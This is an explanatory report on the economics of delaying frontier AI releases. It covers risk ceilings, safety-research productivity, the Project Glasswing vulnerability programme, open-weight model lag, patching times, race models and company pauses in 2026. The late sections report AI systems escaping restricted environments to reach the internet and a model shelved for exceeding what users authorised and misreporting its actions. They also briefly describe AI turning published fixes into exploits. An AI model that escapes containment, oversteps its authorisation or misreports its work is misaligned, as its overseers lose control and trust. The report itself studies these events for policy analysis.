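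The theorems establish the form of the rule but not the speed it should allow. A regulator would still need to estimate how dangerous the technology is and how quickly people can make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the limit, and who should set it, to democratic debate. They also consider only one company, so they leave out pressure from rivals.

They wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and companies had learned a great deal by building them. The break-ins during testing became public over the following months. An adaptive limit is meant to respond to such news, though the theorems don't determine how much it should have tightened.

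### How much safety research can achieve in the time

If a delay is meant to make AI safer, its value depends on how productive the safety research is. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026). Gan starts from two promises a government might want to make about pacing AI. One is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe each month, and the other is a limit on how late development may run, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead.

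At the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month, the monthly risks add up to 0.12 after 12 months, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. The total grows more slowly if safety research steadily lowers the monthly risk, but if the research achieves nothing, each extra month only adds to the danger.

Gan separates the danger of running a model from the danger of building a stronger one. Slower development means each model runs for more months, while the number of steps to the final model stays the same. In one calculation, limits on computing power stretch development from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research has no effect, make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely.

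An early pause can be an exception. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time with the most dangerous models. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. The example assumes that hurrying through the later steps doesn't make each of them more dangerous. If it does, the benefit could disappear.

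Gan's main example covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The government allows up to 12 months of delay, so the period can last up to 30 months.

The final model would pose about 57 times the danger the monthly ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company spends all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes about 34 months, and the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

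Gan then describes a policy that could work, which he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the company stops making its models more capable and spends all its computing power on safety. It then follows its original development path one year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research, instead of half, and spends the rest on safety.

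This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That figure understates the sacrifice, because they would get nothing for the first 30 months. A company is very unlikely to accept this unless a government pays for it or forces it to.

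A regulator with good evidence that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes could have the company spend 7.5 months on safety before resuming development, and let it continue to serve customers afterwards. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8%, but customers would lose much less, only 4.1% of five-year services. Better evidence about research can therefore be very valuable, even if it doesn't make any AI system safer by itself.

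These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the year of acceptable delay. It also judged that outside risk assessment could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it, rather than from any experiment, that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan calls the figures judgments, not estimates, and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%.

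The ceiling also protects less than it appears to. Gan sets it at about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. If the companies stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because the risk stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

The example also bears on when to pause. Under Gan's basic assumptions, the best time for safety research is at the beginning, because everything researchers learn protects every later model. But suppose that, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, and that half of what researchers learned at the start is out of date by the end. A 12-month pause then minimises the total risk if it begins about nine months in. Amodei's claim that today's models make safety research far more productive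 is therefore a reason to slow down now only if waiting for the next models wouldn't make it even more productive.

### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown in the two-year example is how much harm people could discover without a release. Gans doesn't try to settle whether laboratories or real use provide better information about AI. Companies could start to measure how much can be discovered before release by recording when they found each serious fault and whether an affordable test could have caught it earlier. They would need separate figures for different harms, because a company might catch nearly all software faults before release but hardly any social effects.

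Researchers could also learn something about reversibility by studying how quickly schools, hospitals and companies stop using a system after its developer withdraws it, and what they can't recover. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of industries couldn't switch back, but only as an illustration, and the true share may differ greatly between a chatbot and a set of published weights.

The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure, since nobody can observe many worlds and count how often one happens. How long a hidden danger would take to appear is just as uncertain. If it would take 20 years, a few months without incident prove very little, whether people spend them using the technology or waiting.

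Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, or how quickly defences improve while a model is held back. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as whether a new monitoring method catches more misbehaviour and still works on the next model. A regulator could use such results to judge whether further delay was likely to help, but would have to guess how well methods that work on today's faults would work on dangers that no model has yet shown.

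## How long a delay lasts and what society does with it

In computer security, researchers can estimate how long a company can hold back a model before anyone can download a similar one, and count the flaws people fix in the meantime. The most complete example so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Toner's adaptation buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available. The usual stand-in for that date is the release of an open-weight model that performs as well as the older frontier model.

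Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind hadn't scored significantly higher. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

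The lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. A company worried about attackers should probably plan for four months, since a model that is only plausibly as good may be good enough for an attacker.

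Epoch AI thinks it may be understating the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune the models to the public tests. AI companies also don't always release their best models, and Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview for part of this period.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking alone. AISI gave open-weight models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at its simulated corporate network. The best model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. On the network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released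 between January and September 2025.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. But both comparisons are with models older than Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that they don't predict how soon an open-weight model will match it.

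The most recent estimate is a little longer. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer. The date an open-weight model becomes available also depends on its developer's decisions. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

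### What Anthropic reported about Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, but not to the public. The first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

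By 22 May about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic gave a more detailed account of its own search through more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them.

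| Serious open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The number reported includes some flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking, because the maintainers had asked for everything. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the harder cases that were still unpatched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

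Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Anthropic also said that finding flaws had become easy, so progress in software security now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch them.

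Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a product called Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was a weaker model that anyone could already use, so this part of the preparation didn't require the restricted model.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. On launch day, the software developer Willison (2026) supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't support with details.

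Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the claims. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the secrecy meant outsiders waited about three months for evidence that the programme was working. AISI's independent tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, at least at carrying out a long attack. They don't compare how well models find new flaws in real software.

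Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's public records since April. The first row below comes from Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*, and the others come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Recorded as fixed |
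|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", but comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic (2026) explains in the notes to its dashboard that the larger number counts every crash or suspicion the model produced, before anyone checked it. The dashboard also leaves out the partners' own software, where much of the repair work took place.

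A fairer comparison uses the flaws on Anthropic's public list. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 remained in November, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, or about 4%. They had been told about another 4,866 but had not recorded a fix, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193.

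Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic's explanation that it was early in the 90-day period no longer applies to the oldest ones. The 530 serious flaws it had reported by 22 May had all passed 90 days by the end of August. Even if every fix on the November list was for one of these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 41% of them. The true figure could be higher if the list omits some fixes. Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the company listed as fixed.

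The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, but this rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Curl's results may not hold for thousands of other projects, but each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on repairs.

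Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and he takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. It is also weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet made public.

Checking the findings remained the bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This reduces Anthropic's backlog partly by moving the work to volunteers.

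### When others could get a similar model

Anthropic's lead over other closed models was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, 16 days after the launch of Glasswing. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But OpenAI released it with safeguards, so attackers still couldn't use it freely.

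Open-weight models took longer. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the best open-weight model at hacking so far. It still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the most difficult stages of building an exploit, The Decoder reported. In October the security company Hacktron had AI models try to adapt an attack on PHP, the software behind many websites, to new targets. Frontier models did it in hours, but the open-weight models it tested couldn't, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. So six months after Glasswing began, attackers who relied on open-weight models probably still had nothing as good as Mythos Preview.

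Attackers may not need the most capable model if they can start from a published fix, because they don't have to discover the flaw themselves. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. For this kind of attack, the time to prepare had already run out, and users were safe only if they received the update before they were attacked.

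### How long people take to install a fix

Estimates of how long organisations take to install fixes vary because they measure different things.

- The security company Qualys counts individual cases of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Its median time from detecting a case to closing it was 9 days, but 184 million of 527 million cases remained open after 28 days. About 9% had no prospect of closure in the near future, according to Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).
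- Verizon measures how long it takes to patch a flaw fully. Its median rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.
- The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

These figures mostly describe the period before AI greatly increased the number of flaws found. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). An administrator can install many of these fixes in one update, but still has to decide which systems to update first and check that nothing breaks.

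Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and exploitation began three days after disclosure on average, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). That average leaves out the far more numerous flaws that nobody exploited. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI in their operations, and one of its executives said the feared surge in exploitation hadn't materialised. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders do. If they are right, a buffer of four to seven months covers only a small part of that gap.

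### A six-month buffer

Suppose a company gives defenders a new model on day 0, and an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 180. The defenders' model finds a flaw on day 30. A reviewer confirms and reports it on day 60, and the maintainer publishes a fix on day 74. Users then have 106 days to install it before the open-weight model appears.

If *d* is the number of days left and *m* is the median time to install a fix, a simple estimate of the share of systems still exposed at the end is:

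share exposed = 2^(−*d*/*m*)

This assumes that half of the remaining systems install the fix in every period of *m* days. Moody's median of 107 days is the most suitable value for *m*, because nobody has yet exploited the flaw. At that rate, about 50% of systems are still exposed when the buffer ends.

The table shows how the result changes with the median and the date of the fix. In the first row, defenders find and confirm the flaw immediately. In the last row, the report waits three months longer for a reviewer than in the main example.

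| Fix published | Days left | Exposed, 43-day median | Exposed, 87-day median | Exposed, 107-day median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 166 | 7% | 27% | 34% |
| Day 74 | 106 | 18% | 43% | 50% |
| Day 164 | 16 | 77% | 88% | 90% |

In the main example, three more months of delay would cut the share of systems still exposed when the buffer ends from 50% to 28%. Halving the time people take to install fixes would cut it to 25% with no extra delay. If the buffer lasted only four months, the share would be 74%.

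Real patching usually starts faster than this and then slows because some owners never install the fix. A longer delay would therefore probably help less than the formula suggests. An exposed system may also never attract an attacker. On the other hand, the example assumes that attackers do nothing until day 180, but they could start on day 74 by working from the published fix.

### Exams, jobs and laws

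Institutions outside computer security take far longer than six months to change. A teacher can switch from take-home essays to in-class ones by next week, but changing a national examination takes years. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, announced new GCSEs in English and maths in November 2013. Schools began teaching them in September 2015, and pupils first sat the exams in summer 2017. A reform meant to deal with AI would have to go through much the same steps.

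Retraining is also slow. The US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition offered income support for up to 130 weeks to people who retrained. Employers can change whom they hire much sooner. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Economists dispute how much of this gap AI caused, because interest rates rose and technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring in the same years. The gap opened less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, so if AI is the main cause, delaying any one model by six months would not have made much difference.

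Most American firms do not yet use AI. The share that reported using it on the same Census question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, another 3% of firms would start using AI during a six-month delay. Slow adoption gives workers more time to adapt than the pace of model releases suggests, but it also means few employers would learn during the delay which jobs AI will change.

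New laws are slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of these duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal.

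| Adaptation | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Writing a fix for a serious open-source flaw | About two weeks on average |
| Installing fixes on half of affected systems | 43 to 107 days |
| Retraining with support from the US programme | Up to 2.5 years |
| Introducing new GCSEs in England | More than 3.5 years |
| Proposing and applying the EU's high-risk duties | More than 6.5 years |

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power. In October the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to deal with an actively exploited Windows flaw by the Friday of the week Microsoft published the fix. A delay of a few months gives governments time to use powers like this, but they can rarely create new ones that quickly.

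### Whether a delay leads to preparation

Glasswing shows that defenders with enough staff will use early access. Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of flaws while testing Mythos Preview. The effect of the delay itself is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how many of those flaws Mozilla would have fixed if Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the same day. Claude Security customers made 2,100 repairs with a public model, which suggests that much of the repair work depends on having a capable model and people free to use it.

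People also waste time they have been given. Plex, a company whose software lets people stream their own films and music, released fixes for four flaws in early August. By 20 October, about 11 weeks later, attackers were using those flaws to install cryptocurrency-mining software on the computers of users who hadn't installed the update. Microsoft had planned to end its extended security updates for Windows 10 in October 2026, but in June it added another year because many people still hadn't moved to a newer version.

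Extra time can lead people to ask for more, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties. The Commission justified postponing them partly by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That may have been a good reason not to enforce the duties, but the two years between the law's passage and the original deadline hadn't been enough to finish the standards.

Some adaptation starts only when people encounter the technology. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and dropped the ban in May. Schools might have planned better if OpenAI had told them at the end of the previous summer what was coming, but most had little reason to prepare for a product they had never seen. Microsoft began grouping its security fixes by affected system only once there were too many for administrators to consider individually.

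Even defenders with early access learned where the real difficulty lay by using the model. Anthropic first helped people find flaws, then shifted its support towards reporting and fixing them and installing the fixes. On 21 August it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By then Glasswing had been running for four and a half months, longer than Epoch AI's average estimate of the whole buffer. If the money had been available in April, maintainers could have hired help before the reports began to pile up.

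## Why competition makes waiting difficult

Holding back a model gives defenders time to prepare, but rivals may catch up in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic began Project Glasswing. A company's managers may believe that everyone would be safer if all companies waited, but still think that waiting alone would be pointless or ruinous.

### When carelessness wins

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model this problem as a race between two teams to dominate a field of AI. Each team either takes every safety precaution or skips them all. A team that skips them works *s* times as fast, but has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it.

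Suppose that skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% chance of disaster, and that winning at the careful speed earns 100. The model measures earnings per unit of time, so winning 1.5 times as fast earns 150. The table shows a team's expected earnings.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| The team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| The team skips safety | 60 | 30 |

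Each team earns more by skipping safety, whatever its rival does. But if both skip it, each expects to earn 30, when each could have earned 50 if both had been careful.

In general, two careful teams share the prize and get half each, while two careless ones get (1 − *p*) × *s*/2 each. Both are therefore better off being careful when:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

To see which behaviour would prevail, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing better. Carefulness spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. A careful team gets ½ against the first and nothing against the second, and a careless one gets (1 − *p*) × *s* and (1 − *p*) × *s*/2. Comparing the totals gives a stricter condition:

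*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams would do better if all were careful, but most become careless. Above 78%, the danger keeps teams careful without a rule. Below 33%, the teams gain more from speed than they lose through disasters, so a rule that made them careful would leave them worse off.

Two different problems arise when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. At 70%, a team facing a careful rival gets 50 by being careful and only 45 by skipping safety, so it would skip safety only if it feared that its rival would. Reliable proof of what the rival was doing might solve this problem. Below about 67%, a team would gain by skipping safety even if it trusted its rival completely, so somebody would have to impose a penalty as well.

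The penalty for carelessness would have to be large. In the model, a careless team may be caught and lose its earnings for one round of the race. When the prize is large and can be won soon, this risk hardly affects the outcome. Having some teams start out careful and then copy their rival doesn't help much either, because a short race leaves little time to retaliate. Adding more teams makes things worse, since a single careless team can beat all the others.

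### What the race model leaves out

These results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that a careful team gets none of the prize if its rival is careless, even when the rival then has a disaster. If the careful team won the prize in that case, the same calculation would put the upper threshold at about 54% instead of 78%. The results also assume that the prize is near. If it is far off, teams care more about what they earn along the way, and carefulness usually prevails. Han and colleagues find that encouraging some risk-taking can even be beneficial in that case.

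The model's most important omission is harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues found that the thresholds for a short race stay the same if a disaster also hurts the other teams, but the thresholds are based only on the teams' earnings. At a 10% chance of disaster, skipping safety is therefore the better choice in the model. Acting on that result would be terrible if the disaster were a pandemic. The model shows how companies could end up taking risks that none of them wants, but its thresholds are not estimates of how much risk society should accept.

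### A race with a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, the economist who studied monthly risk ceilings, models companies that choose how fast to go. In the model, a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain. Being ahead helps a company win the commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 55% chance of winning.

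Each company decides whether one more month of delay is worthwhile. It accepts the delay only if the total hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period, falls by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan assumes three companies that each discount the future by 0.25% a month (*r*). Gan sets the strength of a lead's effect on who wins (*κ*) at 0.075 and the prize's share of everything at stake (*π*) at one half. Under these assumptions, a company would accept a month of delay only if it cut the hazard by at least about 8.3%. If a common rule set one speed for all three in their joint interest, they would accept a month of delay that cut the hazard by just 0.25%.

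Most of the difference, 7.5 percentage points, comes from companies competing for the prize. Another half point comes from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, since the rest falls on its rivals.

The next table gives Gan's results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Computing power used to improve capabilities | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
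|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one company slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one company achieves 28% to 30% of the reduction from a common rule at the same level. These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier model, in which a careful team loses to a careless one. But if the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

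Safety requirements achieve less when companies remain free to choose their speed. In Gan's model, if every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the racing companies would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75% and use less to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026, an agreement on safety controls, doesn't slow the race in the model, because companies can still choose their speed.

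Gan also finds that if each company immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead by rushing. In practice, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign competitors would read the ones they published.

The model can't prove that real companies race because of the prize, since Gan assumed that they spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose the value of *κ* that produces this split. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65% in the main case. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed speed. The median AI researcher's estimate is lower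 than that, though it isn't an estimate of the risk from a full-speed race.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper interviewed eight people familiar with the process, who blamed competitive pressure. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week.

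OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten some tests, because a computer can mark thousands of answers overnight, but it can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial with novices or give a specialist two months to get to know a model. METR said it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and with simple tools. OpenAI therefore explained how it could run its standard tests faster, but not how it would find the kind of danger that testers had taken two months to notice in GPT-4.

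A few days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

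This clause makes some sense. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT burdens honest users and protects few people. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose company A has ten safeguards and company B releases a similar model with four. A could drop to five and still be more protective than B. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. The company began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it could use the rewrite to give that judgement to somebody else.

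Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't adequate. Its new policy no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

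A team that expects to get nothing if its rival is careless would reason this way. The reasoning may be right, but leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so nearly any of them could say at nearly any time that it lacked a significant lead. If all of them adopted the same policy, none would have to stop. Anthropic has still delayed models since the change, including in November, but the change made it harder for rivals and governments to count on such restraint.

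### Who waited in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale training continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

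The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted them 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used, so even 11 days was enough time to find and fix real problems.

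But nobody outside OpenAI could have planned around the pause. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that the pause had ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had decided to wait until OpenAI resumed training would have waited about three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. OpenAI never released it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

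Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google mostly didn't slow down, though on 28 October it gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders to gather feedback and strengthen its safeguards (Newsbricks, *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities*, 2026). Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced on Google's behalf that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). It was one of three Gemini 4 models that Google introduced in November (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026).

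| What the company held back | How long | Cost it disclosed | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June | Probably much of a several-month lead | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August |
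| Meta: Muse | Unknown | None | Unknown, because the dates are |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | None | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, with a successor after 50 days | None | Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google: general release of Gemini 4 Carbon | 13 days | None | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |

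Rivals apparently kept releasing models when OpenAI paused in September, but they may not have been taking advantage of the pause. Anthropic had finished training Opus 5.5 before the pause began, so it would probably have released the model that week anyway. To find out whether rivals respond to a pause, researchers would need to know what release schedules they had before it.

A company also loses less by pausing training when it already has models waiting for release. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna and then GPT-6.1 Sol, so its customers may not have noticed the pause. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) cited the launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna as part of a "breakneck" series of releases.

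### Revenue and investors

Suppose an AI company earns $60 billion a year and a new model would increase that by 5%. Holding the model back for 50 days would cost about $410 million. If the delay also led 1% of its customers to move to a rival for two years, the company would lose another $1.2 billion. The company may therefore worry more about losing customers than about the sales it would miss during the delay.

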